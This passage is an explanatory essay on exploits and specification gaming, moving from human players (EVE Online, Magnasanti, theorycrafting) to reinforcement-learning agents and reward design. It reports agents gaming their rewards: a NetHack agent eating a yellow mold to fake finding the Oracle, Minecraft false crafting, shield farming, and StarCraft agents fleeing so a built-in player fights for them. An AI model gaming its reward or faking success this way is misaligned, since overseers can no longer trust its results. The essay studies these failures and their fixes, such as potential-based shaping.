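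The sums are less certain. Engadget's *CCP addresses EVE faction warfare exploit, players punished* (2012) values the proceeds at $175,000. An earlier Engadget report explains that this was the price of the game time that five trillion ISK could buy. In Prima Games' interview *CCP*, the company's security administrator, Sean Conover, said CCP had not verified the five trillion, but he put the number of points in the "low single-digit billions". The two figures are compatible, since 2.5 billion points at 2,000 ISK each would be worth five trillion. But the group's own selling had pushed prices down, so the goods may have fetched less.

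CCP wanted to reward risk, and its formula used the value of the losses as a proxy. This seems reasonable in an ordinary fight, because people don't want to lose expensive ships. The proxy fails when the same people control both ships, and fails worse when they can also set the price of the cargo. The players changed one of the numbers the game used to calculate their reward, which makes this case closer to reward tampering than the boat race was, although they did so by buying and selling in the ordinary market.

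### A city built for one number

Players of SimCity 3000 build a city without being given anything to maximise. They may care about its finances, its appearance or how well its simulated inhabitants live. Vincent Ocasla, an architecture student in the Philippines, chose to maximise the population. According to The Outline's *You can’t beat an unwinnable game, but you can break it*, he began planning in 2006 and finished Magnasanti, a city of 6,005,407 people, in 2009.

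The player tested ideas in other cities and took notes, much as a glitch hunter does. He told Vice in *The Totalitarian Buddhist Who Beat Sim City* that the theory alone took a year and a half. The finished city has no traffic or crime, and its inhabitants can walk to work without leaving their block. It also has suffocating air pollution, high unemployment, and no schools, hospitals or fire stations. The interviewer remarked that none of the inhabitants seemed to live past 50 (The Outline puts the limit at 55).

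Health measures would have lengthened the sims' lives, but Ocasla decided against them. "Health of the sims was not a priority, relative to the main objective," he said. Like charm in the invented role-playing game, health took resources and added too little to the number he was maximising. Policing was worth the resources because, by his account, it controlled a population that had every reason to rebel.

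Magnasanti is an unusual case of min-maxing because Ocasla wanted people to notice what it had sacrificed. He described the aim as "sick and twisted", and said he had meant to magnify the ambitions of dictators and planners. He also compared it to making profit an absolute objective in the real world. According to the blog mammoth (2010), building Magnasanti showed very little about how to build cities and a great deal about how to manipulate SimCity's rules. That seems right about the layout, but Ocasla's broader point, that pursuing a single objective can mean sacrificing everything else, doesn't depend on SimCity modelling cities accurately.

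### Does optimising spoil a game?

Ocasla enjoyed his project, but designers often worry that players will make themselves miserable by optimising. Johnson put it bluntly: "Given the opportunity, players will optimize the fun out of a game." Koster (2003) argued in *Theory of Fun* that players who see an optimal path will take it instead of playing as the designer intended. They try to make the game predictable, which makes it boring.

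Johnson's examples are mostly of players choosing tedious work because it gives them an advantage. Characters in Morrowind improve their skills through repetition, so people spent hours running into walls to improve their athletics. In earlier Civilization games, an empire producing 21 units of research a turn would have 105 after five turns, and if the next technology needed only 100, the other five were lost. Players therefore visited their cities and adjusted their taxes every turn to avoid the waste. Johnson says that many knew they were spoiling the game but couldn't stop, and that once players know about an exploit, they can't go back to playing without it.

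Johnson is drawing on his experience as a designer, and he gives no figures for how many players behaved this way. At least one reader of his column had the opposite experience with infinite city sleaze. In Alpha Centauri, a similar game, this reader built four or five excellent cities and ignored more than 200 others to avoid managing them. Johnson also acknowledges that some exploits are fun, such as bouncing on a turtle shell in Super Mario Bros. for endless extra lives, a trick the designers included on purpose.

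He objects most to strategies that leave players nothing to choose. In game theory, a strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do. A degenerate strategy needn't meet that test. It might lose in some rare situation and still be so strong that everyone trying to win uses it.

In a hypothetical fighting game, throws beat blocks, blocks beat punches and punches beat throws. No move is always best, so a player has to guess what the opponent will do. The designer then adds a fireball that beats each of the other moves nine times out of ten. Against an opponent who uses the fireball, another fireball wins half the time and any other move wins one time in ten, so both players should always choose the fireball and no longer have a decision to make.

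David Sirlin, who designs competitive games, argues in *Playing to Win Overview* that people who want to win should make whatever legal moves help them do so. He uses the word "scrub", already common among players, for someone who refuses to use strong tactics because they are "cheap". One such player complained when Sirlin threw him five times in a row in Street Fighter. Throws are there to punish players who only block, but his opponent had in effect made up a rule against them.

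Sirlin's main argument is that players can't tell whether a tactic is unbeatable until they have used it against opponents who are trying hard to beat it. Most tactics that seem unbeatable turn out to have counters, and the counters have counters of their own. In Street Fighter Alpha 2, players found a bug that let them land the game's most powerful attack on opponents who should have been able to block it. Using the bug became the dominant tactic, but players developed new strategies around it, and Sirlin thinks the result was a great game.

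Sirlin admits exceptions, and one is similar to the invented fireball. Akuma, a secret character in a version of Street Fighter, would win nine or ten out of ten matches against any other character, and players quickly agreed to ban him. Sirlin also accepts that playing to win makes some games less fun. He calls these games degenerate and blames the developer.

Johnson agrees that the rules are at fault, so he and Sirlin are closer than their slogans suggest. Much of their remaining difference comes from the games they have in mind. In Street Fighter, an opponent who keeps losing to a tactic has a reason to look for a counter, whereas a Morrowind player can keep raising the athletics skill by running into a wall, with no opponent to stop it. But competition doesn't always help, and Johnson says the tax adjustments were worse in multiplayer Civilization, where anyone who didn't bother with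 them fell behind.

### What calculation did to World of Warcraft

This pressure to keep up is central to *Optimizing Play*, Paul's 2011 study of World of Warcraft, an online game in which groups of players fight difficult monsters in "raids". Paul looked at what players had written about theorycrafting, the use of mathematics and statistics to find the best way of playing. Theorycrafters tested attacks on a character that couldn't die, recorded what happened in raids and tried to work out the game's hidden formulas. Their main forum, Elitist Jerks, had almost half a million readers a month, about 5 percent of the game's players.

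The game seems to offer a great deal of choice. At the time it had ten classes, each with three specialisations, and many kinds of equipment and enchantment. Theorycrafters tried to find the best combination, sometimes for tiny gains. One player described working to raise a character's damage from 902 to 904 per second, a gain of about 0.2 percent.

Their findings also affected people who did no calculations. Another player, who denied being a theorycrafter, had adopted the standard build for his class because he cared more about damage than about playing the way he liked. Guilds, the teams that organise raids, enforced such choices. One required members to know how to min-max a character, and another told people who didn't want to min-max not to apply. Paul concludes that choices had come to have right and wrong answers, even for raiders who would have preferred to experiment.

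Measurement had a further effect, because damage was easier to count than some other contributions to a raid. A healer may prevent a disaster without producing an impressive number. A blogger Paul quotes pointed out that a professor who gives twice as many lectures isn't twice as good. (The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a broader worry, that simple metrics can replace a person's own values.)

Many players in the study also said they had gained a better understanding of the game, and some enjoyed the mathematics for its own sake. One of the game's designers, known as Ghostcrawler, said that the company kept many formulas secret partly to give players something to investigate. He wrote that theorycrafting would be dead if players knew everything for certain.

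Paul provides good evidence of what some guilds demanded and what players argued about, but weaker evidence of how far the whole game changed, because forum posters are unlikely to be typical and he didn't measure how much anybody enjoyed playing. Players may also have optimised for reasons that had little to do with finding the best build. In *The Business of Play*, Nielsen interviewed six people who had been paid to help others through the game, and argues that financial pressure often made optimisation necessary. Six former sellers can't represent ordinary players, but they had an incentive that Paul says little about.

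In *Optimizing Play*, Paul (2024) compares the problem to a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest ruin something they share. Each player gains by finding a better strategy, but if everyone adopts it, the game becomes stale for all of them.

Fedchun (2026), in *Optimizing Play*, a review of the book, doubts that players exhaust games in this way. Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game from 2001, has never had an update, and players still find ways for supposedly weak characters to beat strong ones. Tetris players recently reached higher scores with a new way of pressing the buttons. Fedchun also points to speedrunning, which Paul himself says has stayed fresh despite optimisation and repetition. A guild that insists on the standard build gives its members less reason to look for new techniques.

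## How do learning agents come to exploit the games they are trained on?

Theorycrafters work out that a build is strong before they use it. An agent that learns a game from scratch by reinforcement learning can't begin this way, because it has no information about what earns reward until it has received some. At first it presses buttons more or less at random. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so when an action happens to earn some, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it, and each further reward strengthens the tendency. An accidental action can therefore become a habit, even if it has nothing to do with what the designer wanted.

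Suppose a game pays 100 points for finishing a level and 5 points for hitting a target that reappears before the next attempt. Early in training, an agent that heads for the exit finishes 1 percent of the time, and an agent that stays near the target hits it 30 percent of the time. The expected rewards per attempt are

exit: 0.01 × 100 = 1

target: 0.30 × 5 = 1.5.

On average, training will first strengthen the habit of staying near the target, even though finishing is worth twenty times as much as a hit.

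The habit is then hard to reverse. Let p be the probability that the agent goes for the target. Under one of the simplest learning rules, known as policy gradient, the average change in the agent's preference for the target after each attempt is proportional to

p(1 − p)(1.5 − 1).

The last bracket is the difference between the two expected rewards, and its sign determines which habit grows stronger. The factor p(1 − p) scales the speed of change. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent tries both options equally often (p = 0.5) and falls to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For the same difference in reward, an agent that nearly always goes for the target changes about 25 times more slowly than one that tries both equally often, even if the exit has become the better choice.

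The agent also gets better at whatever it practises. If practice raises its hit rate to 90 percent, aiming for the target earns an average of 4.5 points per attempt. Heading for the exit, which is worth 100 points, would have to succeed more than 4.5 percent of the time to earn more. But an agent that heads for the exit once in 100 attempts, and reaches it in one in 100 of those, finishes only about once in 10,000 attempts. Luck can still change the outcome, since one early finish earns as much as 20 hits.

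For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained a model to imitate people playing the building game Minecraft in online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long series of other items. One version of the model could already get logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. When the researchers trained it further on rewards alone, it learned to get only those four items. They think that while it was learning to collect them, it forgot its other skills, which hadn't yet earned rewards. It got further when they added a penalty for playing differently from the imitation model and gradually weakened that penalty during training.

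The paper also calls its own reward function deceptive in places. The quickest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe. An agent that does this leaves behind its crafting table, which it needs to earn the later reward for making a stone pickaxe.

### Staying upstairs in NetHack

The NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels in 2021 look like another product of this process, and Dharna and colleagues say that the agents learned to do it. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), written by the competition's organisers, attributes more of this behaviour to people. Entrants could either train an agent or write its rules by hand, and hand-written programs took the top three places.

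Two of the leading entries in the neural-network track appear to have stayed on the first level. The better one used its network only for fighting and explored the dungeon by rules its programmers wrote, so they presumably decided that it should stay there. The other may have learned from its reward to stay. Hambro and colleagues describe such restrictions as intentional, and say that many teams put a high score over progress through the dungeon.

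The organisers' ranking method encouraged this. It ranked entries by games won and then by median score, and since no entry won a game, the median decided the ranking. Every entry had to play a rotation of characters, some much weaker than others. Suppose an entry plays three characters who score 1,000, 1,000 and 30,000 when they explore. Its median is 1,000. If they all stay upstairs and score 3,000 each, the median triples, although the average falls from about 10,700 to 3,000. Some entries also ended their games on purpose after reaching a certain score, to avoid running out of time.

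The programs that stayed upstairs easily ran out of food, and fainting from hunger contributed to many of the deaths. Even the winning program had a median score of only 5,300. The average score in a sample of 20,000 games that people won was 6.98 million, though some experts try to win with the lowest score they can.

An agent trained on NetHack's score can also do the opposite and go down too fast. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) compared agents trained on different rewards. The agent trained only on the score hurried down the dungeon, where new levels and their gold bring quick points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. Another agent was rewarded according to a language model's preferences among the messages that appear during play, with no reward for score. It killed more monsters, lived longer and scored higher. The quick points seem to have taught the first agent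 a habit that kept it from earning more, as the target did in the invented game.

Researchers still train agents on the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) does this but also reports a separate measure of progress, based on games that people have played. Because this measure isn't part of the reward, it can reveal an agent that has learned to raise its score without getting closer to winning.

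### Watching the flowers

Some exploits have nothing to do with a game's score. An agent playing Pokémon Red may press buttons tens of thousands of times before it achieves anything important, so the programmer Peter Whidden gave his agent a curiosity bonus, a reward for seeing something new. His program stored shrunken screenshots and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen wasn't close to any of them.

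This worked at first, and the agent soon left its starting room and went outdoors. It then stopped in a part of the first town where the water and flowers were animated and people walked about. According to Whidden, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, random combinations of these produced a steady stream of rewards that were much easier to get than those for travelling to the next town. If five things on a screen can each appear in four positions, they can produce 4⁵, or 1,024, different screens without the agent taking a step.

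Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new. Suppose the flowers change 3 percent of the picture and walking into a new area changes 40 percent. Raising the threshold from 2 percent to 10 percent would remove the reward for the flowers but keep the reward for walking into a new area.

Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, because an agent that seeks surprises could get stuck watching random static on a screen. Dharna and colleagues point out that Whidden's case depended on a reward for novelty, random animations and an agent that worked from raw pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present would have had no reason to watch them, though it might have found another source of novelty.

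Newer Pokémon projects have tried other rewards. *PokeRL* (2026) reads the player's position from the game's memory and gives 1 point for each new tile, so an agent gains no points by watching flowers. It also rewards distance moved, which an agent could presumably exploit by walking back and forth, and deducts small amounts for loops, repeated button presses and standing still.

An additional reward doesn't always clearly help. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed parts of the reward one at a time. Agents passed an average of 4.6 milestones without the reward for raising their Pokémon's levels, and 4.2 with it. The results varied too much to draw a conclusion from that difference, but even with the reward, the agents didn't come close to the human average of 7.

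### Successes that never happened

The best-known NetHack exploit comes from a task in which the agent has to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent gets 50 points for reaching her and nothing otherwise. Before Motif, no agent had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human demonstrations.

Klissarov and colleagues showed pairs of in-game messages to the language model Llama 2 and recorded which it preferred. They then trained a second model to turn those preferences into numbers, and gave the agent a combined reward:

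total reward = a × (reward from the language model's preferences) + b × (reward for the task),

where a and b are fixed weights. They also reduced the first kind of reward each time a message reappeared in the same game, so that the agent couldn't profit much from repeating one event.

When the researchers looked at how the agent was playing, they found that it almost never went past the first level, even though it had seemed to do very well. The 2023 version of the paper reports a success rate of about 30 percent, while Dharna and colleagues, who cite a 2024 version, give 40 percent.

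The agent stayed there, for thousands of turns if necessary, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold. While a character is hallucinating, NetHack draws monsters as other creatures. The agent then approached another monster and waited, without fighting back if attacked, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The program that tested for success checked only what a nearby character looked like, so it awarded the 50 points.

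Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because combining two rewards produced a behaviour that neither produced alone. The agent with only the task reward never found the trick. An agent with only the language model's preferences played somewhat like people do and had nothing to gain from a false Oracle. Other researchers still use the task. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) includes it but acknowledges that agents can hack the reward.

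OpenAI's Minecraft agent got credit for items it hadn't made. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the ingredients reach the crafting grid, the item can show up in the inventory anyway. The player can't use it, and the game doesn't count it as crafted, but OpenAI's reward function treated it as obtained.

The agent used this trick to get the 1-point reward for a crafting table. Under the published list of rewards, an agent that collects everything up to its first diamond pickaxe earns 40 points, and in ordinary play 36 of those come after the crafting table. The false table earned the point immediately but left the agent unable to make a wooden pickaxe, the first step towards most of the remaining points.

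Older programs found similar shortcuts without such elaborate rewards. An agent playing Q*bert ran up its score through a fault in the game, and one playing Road Runner killed itself at the end of level 1. In 2013, a program by Tom Murphy paused Tetris just before losing and left it paused. The program chose each button press by looking a short way ahead, rather than by learning from repeated rewards, and pausing was the only choice that didn't lead to defeat.

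### Why people usually pass over such solutions

People bring a great deal of knowledge to a game, and *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much they depend on it. For example, a player who ate a yellow mold and then saw the Oracle on the first level would know that it wasn't really her.

Researchers built a small platform game in which the player had to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew it in several ways to hide familiar visual cues or make them confusing, without changing the rules or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The researchers asked them to finish as quickly as possible but didn't explain the goal.

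| What players saw | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The original pictures | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hiding where the objects were | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| None of the usual visual cues about objects | 20 minutes | 40 |

Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 did with plain blocks. The last version was so hard that many people gave up, and the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. The 20-minute average may understate how hard it was if it leaves out those who gave up.

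Hiding what the objects in a game were had little effect on a learning agent. Dubey and colleagues used a simpler game for this comparison because the full one was too hard for the agents of the time. People finished the simpler game in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million. Replacing the pictures with plain blocks or adding decoys made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long only when objects that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network was designed to treat similar patterns similarly.

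These results explain why people learn so much faster, but a smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to explaining why they miss exploits. It used a game with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

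The researchers designed this game to make human assumptions fail, so it can't be used to estimate how often they fail in ordinary games. But it shows that the knowledge that helps people play quickly can also keep them from exploring. Most players have no reason to stand beside some flowers for an hour to see whether anything happens, but a random agent can do so without one. Speedrunners do search unpromising places, but they usually have to make a deliberate effort to ignore what players seem meant to do.

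Another explanation is that people might leave the hidden rewards even if they knew about them, because watching flowers is dull or because they wanted to see the rest of the game. The experiment doesn't test this, because its players didn't know about the rewards and never had to choose between them and the princess. But Morrowind players put up with running into walls for hours because they knew it would improve their athletics.

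### Do better agents game less?

If people avoid many exploits because of what they know, we might expect agents with more knowledge or skill to avoid them too. The NetHack and Minecraft agents both started with some human knowledge, but the evidence from them conflicts.

In NetHack, the more capable agent found an exploit that weaker ones missed. Training on the language model's preferences had taught it to fight and stay alive, so it had more chances to encounter unusual events. Suppose the hallucination trick requires four things to happen: the agent meets a mold, kills and eats it, finds another monster it can stand beside, and sees that monster turn into the Oracle. If each step has a 10 percent chance, the full sequence happens once in 10,000 games. An agent with a 50 percent chance at each of the first two steps would complete it once in 400 games, so training would have far more chances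 to turn it into a habit.

A capable agent won't necessarily use an exploit. Klissarov and colleagues also reworded their instructions to the language model, keeping the meaning almost the same. The agent trained with the new wording scored about as well in NetHack as the first, but on the Oracle task it learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. A small change in the language model's preferences was apparently enough for training to produce a different solution.

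OpenAI compared two starting points for training an agent to play Minecraft. The first was a general model that had learned from a wide range of videos. Further training led it into false crafting, which the researchers suspect was the main reason it failed to learn even the steps leading to a pickaxe. The second, an "early-game" model, had extra training on the first few minutes of play, when people consistently make crafting tables and simple tools, and it avoided false crafting.

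This model was more focused, though not necessarily better. It resembled an agent in the invented game that could already reach the exit fairly often. Real crafting succeeded from the start, so training could strengthen it before the agent came across false crafting. That fits the researchers' hypothesis, but the comparison doesn't rule out other differences between the two models as the cause.

The reward from an exploit, compared with playing as intended, also matters. Once an agent can make advanced tools, it gives up most of the 36 later points for one early point if it uses false crafting. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent at this stage would abandon the trick even if it rediscovered it. More skill should therefore make agents less likely to keep using exploits of this kind, provided they get far enough to discover that playing as intended scores more.

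The same is probably true of staying upstairs in NetHack. A program that could win the game would usually score far more by winning than by killing weak monsters on the first level. But finding the false Oracle earns the same 50 points as finding the real one, and the real one is harder to find. When Klissarov and colleagues tested their method on a version of the task that didn't count hallucinated Oracles, the agent still did well but succeeded less often. Even an agent that could reach the real Oracle every time would earn the same 50 points, so that reward would give it no reason to stop eating the mold.

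## How do designers close exploits, and why do new ones appear?

The NetHack agent would have kept eating yellow molds until someone changed the task. Game developers have the same problem with players, but they have more ways to respond. They can fix the code, change the reward for an exploit, punish players who use it, turn it into a feature, or leave it alone.

In EVE Online, CCP corrected the code so that the game no longer paid for cargo that survived an explosion, and it punished the five players by taking back their gains.

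Bungie made an exploit in Destiny, an online shooter, less rewarding about two weeks after the game came out in September 2014. Players had found a cave where enemies reappeared after six seconds. They lined up outside, fired into the dark and ran in to collect the loot. According to GameSpot's *Destiny's Treasure Cave Shut Down by Bungie*, this had become the most popular and efficient way to earn items. Bungie left the cave in place but raised the delay to 40 seconds. The company said it admired how quickly people had organised themselves, but added that "shooting at a black hole for hours on end isn't our dream". It also promised more loot for completing activities, to make playing as intended more rewarding.

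The next month Bungie added a joke to the cave. The Christian Post's *Bungie Closes Down Destiny Loot Cave and Inserts an Easter Egg* reports that players who disturbed some remains there got the message "A million deaths are not enough for Master Rahool". Rahool is the character who decodes players' loot. Capcom went further and kept an accident in Street Fighter II. Its developers had noticed that a well-timed attack could land before the opponent had recovered from the previous one. These sequences, or combos, became a standard part of fighting games.

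Strafe-jumping in the Quake shooters is a fault that the developer left alone. By jumping and steering at an angle, players can move faster than the normal running speed. This works because the game limits only the part of a player's speed that lies in the direction of the current push. Suppose the limit is 10 and the player is already moving forward at 10. A push straight ahead adds nothing. But in a direction 60 degrees to one side, the player's speed is only 10 × cos 60°, or 5, so the game allows the push. If it adds 1 unit in that direction, the new speed is

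√(10² + 2 × 10 × 1 × cos 60° + 1²) = √111 ≈ 10.5.

Jumping keeps the player off the ground, where friction would remove the extra speed. John Carmack, the programmer behind the games, considered this a bug and tried to remove it from Quake III, but he disliked how his fix affected ordinary running.

Most of these exploits broke a rule that nobody had written into the game. Scully-Blaker, in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, separates a game's explicit rules, which apply in practice, from its implicit rules, which players generally assume. A speedrun can break the implicit rules without breaking the explicit ones. In these terms, a patch often makes an implicit rule explicit. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about training environments, where researchers leave some limits unwritten because a person would respect them anyway.

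### Which faults get fixed

Developers usually publish a list of changes, called patch notes, with each update. For *We'll Fix It in Post*, Truelove, Santana de Almeida and Ahmed (2021) collected a year of these notes for each of 30 popular games on Steam, the largest store for PC games. They sorted 12,122 bug fixes from 723 updates into 20 types, including exploits, which they defined as bugs that give players an unfair benefit.

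Exploits were among the three rarest types of problem and the least likely to be fixed in an urgent update. The most common types were wrong information, faulty graphics, and actions that players could perform when they shouldn't or couldn't perform when they should. The researchers counted an update as urgent if its notes called it a hotfix, it came out unusually soon after the last one, or its notes were unusually short. By this measure, 219 of the 580 fixes for crashes, or 38 percent, were urgent.

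However, developers took exploits seriously. Truelove and colleagues also asked 47 developers whether each type of bug was likely to harm the game severely. Exploits received the third-highest number of "strongly agree" answers, after crashes and faulty actions. The researchers couldn't explain the mismatch.

Some of this may come from how the researchers found the fixes. Their script searched the notes for words such as "fix" and "corrected". Bungie's note about the loot cave contained neither. Bungie wrote that the enemies had "realized the futility of their endless assault" and described the longer delays as "normalized". The loot cave was in the first game and the study covered Destiny 2, but the script would probably have missed any change described in the same way. The researchers also gave each fault a single label based on its main effect, so they may have counted some exploits as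 other types of fault. And a crash can stop anyone from playing, while an exploit may need only a quiet change to a price or a timer in the next regular update.

### Why the next exploit is already there

Players kept farming after Bungie closed the cave. GameRevolution's *Bungie Shuts Down Destiny's "Loot Cave"* was soon updated to mention a "Treasure Cave 2.0". By mid-October, according to Engadget's *Destiny hotfixes out a loot cave, players uncover more DLC areas* (2014), Bungie was preparing to cut off another cave, and The Christian Post reported that yet another farming spot had appeared. GamesRadar+'s *Destiny 2*, an article about the sequel's Witch Queen expansion, describes players opening the same treasure chest over and over until Bungie released a hotfix.

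An invented example shows why new exploits keep appearing. Suppose a player can earn 100 items an hour at one cave, 60 at another, 40 from a chest and 20 by playing missions. Players who want only loot will use the first cave. If the developer cuts its yield by 85 percent, to 15, they will move to the second cave, not to the missions. To make missions the best choice, the developer has to find and reduce everything that yields more than 20, or raise the missions above 60. Bungie planned to do some of both, by reducing cave farming and rewarding activities more generously.

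Reinforcement learning produces the same pattern when an agent explores enough. If a patch removes the behaviour that earns the most reward, further training favours the next best one the agent finds, even if the researcher doesn't want it.

Patches can also fail because they fix one cause of a fault and miss others. In 2019 the developers of Warframe announced twice, a month apart, that they had fixed the same fault in one of the game's tests. One developer in Truelove and colleagues' survey said it is easier to find the code that passed on bad data in one crash than to make sure all the code passes on good data. Another said that old bugs often return with new features, because the original fix dealt with one combination of features and left the rest fragile.

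An update may introduce faults of its own. *Studying the Urgent Updates of Popular Games on the Steam Platform* (Lin, Bezemer and Hassan, 2017) examined 50 popular games and found that those with frequent updates had a higher proportion of updates released on the same day as another update. This may be because updates often need fixing, or because studios that release updates frequently find it easier to add one more.

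Even when a patch works as planned, players start searching again for the best strategy. In *Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches*, Zhang and Keegan (2022) surveyed players of Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players choose from more than 100 characters. Of the 449 who answered, 98.9 percent said they looked for information when a patch came out, and 89.5 percent said they changed which characters they chose. The respondents were keen players, and nearly nine in ten had spent over 1,000 hours on the game.

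Zhang and Keegan also counted how often people chose each character in the 30 days before and after each of 11 patches, across about 532 million matches (the paper's abstract says 53 million). They scored each patch by the number and kind of its changes, giving changes to characters more weight than changes to wandering monsters. Patches with higher scores disrupted people's choices more, but only temporarily. Players then settled on new favourites, which may have been no closer to what the designers wanted.

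### Hide-and-seek without an edge

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment went through several rounds of fixes and new exploits, and the researchers made only some of the fixes. They stopped hiders from running off with a wall by enclosing the playground and adding a penalty. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasted 240 steps, with no reward for the first 96 while the hiders prepared. On each later step, hiders got 1 point if they were all hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. An agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square got −10.

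The penalty works only if it applies on every step an agent spends outside the square. A hidden agent outside then gets 1 − 10 = −9 per step, which is worse than the −1 for being seen inside. If it applied once per game, a hider who escaped and stayed hidden for all 144 scoring steps would still finish with 134 points.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to climb in using ramps, and the hiders took 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps away at the edge of the playground. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies to emerge. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. More than two-thirds of that training came after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away, so researchers who stopped earlier might have concluded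 that no exploits remained.

The hiders also found a fault in the walls that kept them from running away. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers couldn't get it back.

Hiders learned to counter the surfing without a patch from the researchers, by locking every box before building their shelter. Street Fighter players similarly find counters to tactics that seem unbeatable. The hiders' counter was incomplete, because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and it didn't fix the underlying fault in the simulator.

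### StarCraft agents that let someone else fight

Researchers encountered two exploits in a row when they built the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit in an army, and the agents have to learn to fight together. The designers gave them points for reducing an enemy's health or shields to help them learn.

The Protoss, one of the game's armies, have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped killing these enemies when they could, and instead kept letting the shields recover and shooting them down again. Suppose an enemy has 50 points of health and 50 of shields, and each point of damage earns 1 point of reward. Killing it straight away earns 100. Shooting down the shields three times earns 150, and the enemy is still alive to earn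 more from. The mistake is the same as in CoastRunners, where the targets reappeared.

The other exploit involved no extra points for damage. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalled that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. Control then returned to StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which fought fairly well and won for them. The researchers closed this exploit by changing what happened at the boundary.

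Dharna and colleagues say this happened after a patch stopped the shield farming, whereas Foerster says it happened in the first experiments without the extra points. Both could be right if the patch removed those points. Either way, the agents now had the sensible objective of winning, and they met it without learning to fight.

### Eurisko and the changing tournament

In an older example, a person and a program working together found a new exploit after a rule change addressed their first one. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat entered a tournament based on the role-playing game Traveller with help from Eurisko, a program he wrote to discover its own rules of thumb. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. In 1981 Lenat won with many small, slow, heavily armed ships, while his opponents mostly used conventional fleets. The organisers changed the rules for 1982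 to reward fleets that could move quickly, but Lenat won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow down the others.

The wins came in public competition, but the account of how Eurisko arrived at the fleets comes from Lenat. He said he regularly went through the program's results and threw out ideas he thought were bad, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit. We can't tell from this how far Eurisko would have got alone. But the new rules did leave an opening, because they rewarded a fast fleet without forbidding players to sink their own slow ships.

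### Extra rewards that agents can't farm

The StarCraft designers' points for damage are an example of shaping, the use of extra rewards to speed up learning. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which shaping rewards designers can add without ever changing which behaviour is best.

The researcher first gives every state of the game a number, Φ, known as its potential. A state nearer the goal would usually get a higher one. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

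F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ is 1, the agent receives the change in potential.

Suppose a racing game has a checkpoint. One designer awards 10 points whenever the agent crosses it going forward. Another gives the track a potential of 0 before the checkpoint and 10 after it, with γ equal to 1.

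| What the agent does | 10-point bonus | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses forward | +10 | +10 |
| Goes back | 0 | −10 |
| Crosses forward again | +10 | +10 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

After 50 forward crossings, with 49 trips back between them, the bonus has paid 500 points and the potential still only 10.

The same thing happens on any route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, its extra rewards add up to

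[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In this telescoping sum, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. With a discount, the reward at step t counts γᵗ times as much, and the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). For example, if γ is 0.9, crossing the checkpoint gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Going back on the next step gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which counts as 0.9 × −10 = −9, so the round trip again adds up to zero.

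The potential at the end of the game also matters. If an agent could crash just past the checkpoint and keep its 10 points, it might learn to do so. The designer prevents this by setting the potential of every final state to 0, so the last step takes back whatever the agent has gained. The extra reward then totals −Φ(s₀) for every way of playing from the same start. Adding the same number to every option doesn't change their order, so the best behaviour without the extra reward is still the best with it, but the agent gets useful feedback earlier.

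Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward that can't be written in this form will make the wrong behaviour best in at least one task. To use such a reward safely, a designer needs to know something more about the task.

In the StarCraft example, the potential could be the negative of the enemy's combined health and shields. Shooting down 50 points of shields would raise the potential by 50, and it would fall by 50 when the shields grew back. With γ equal to 1, the cycle would earn nothing.

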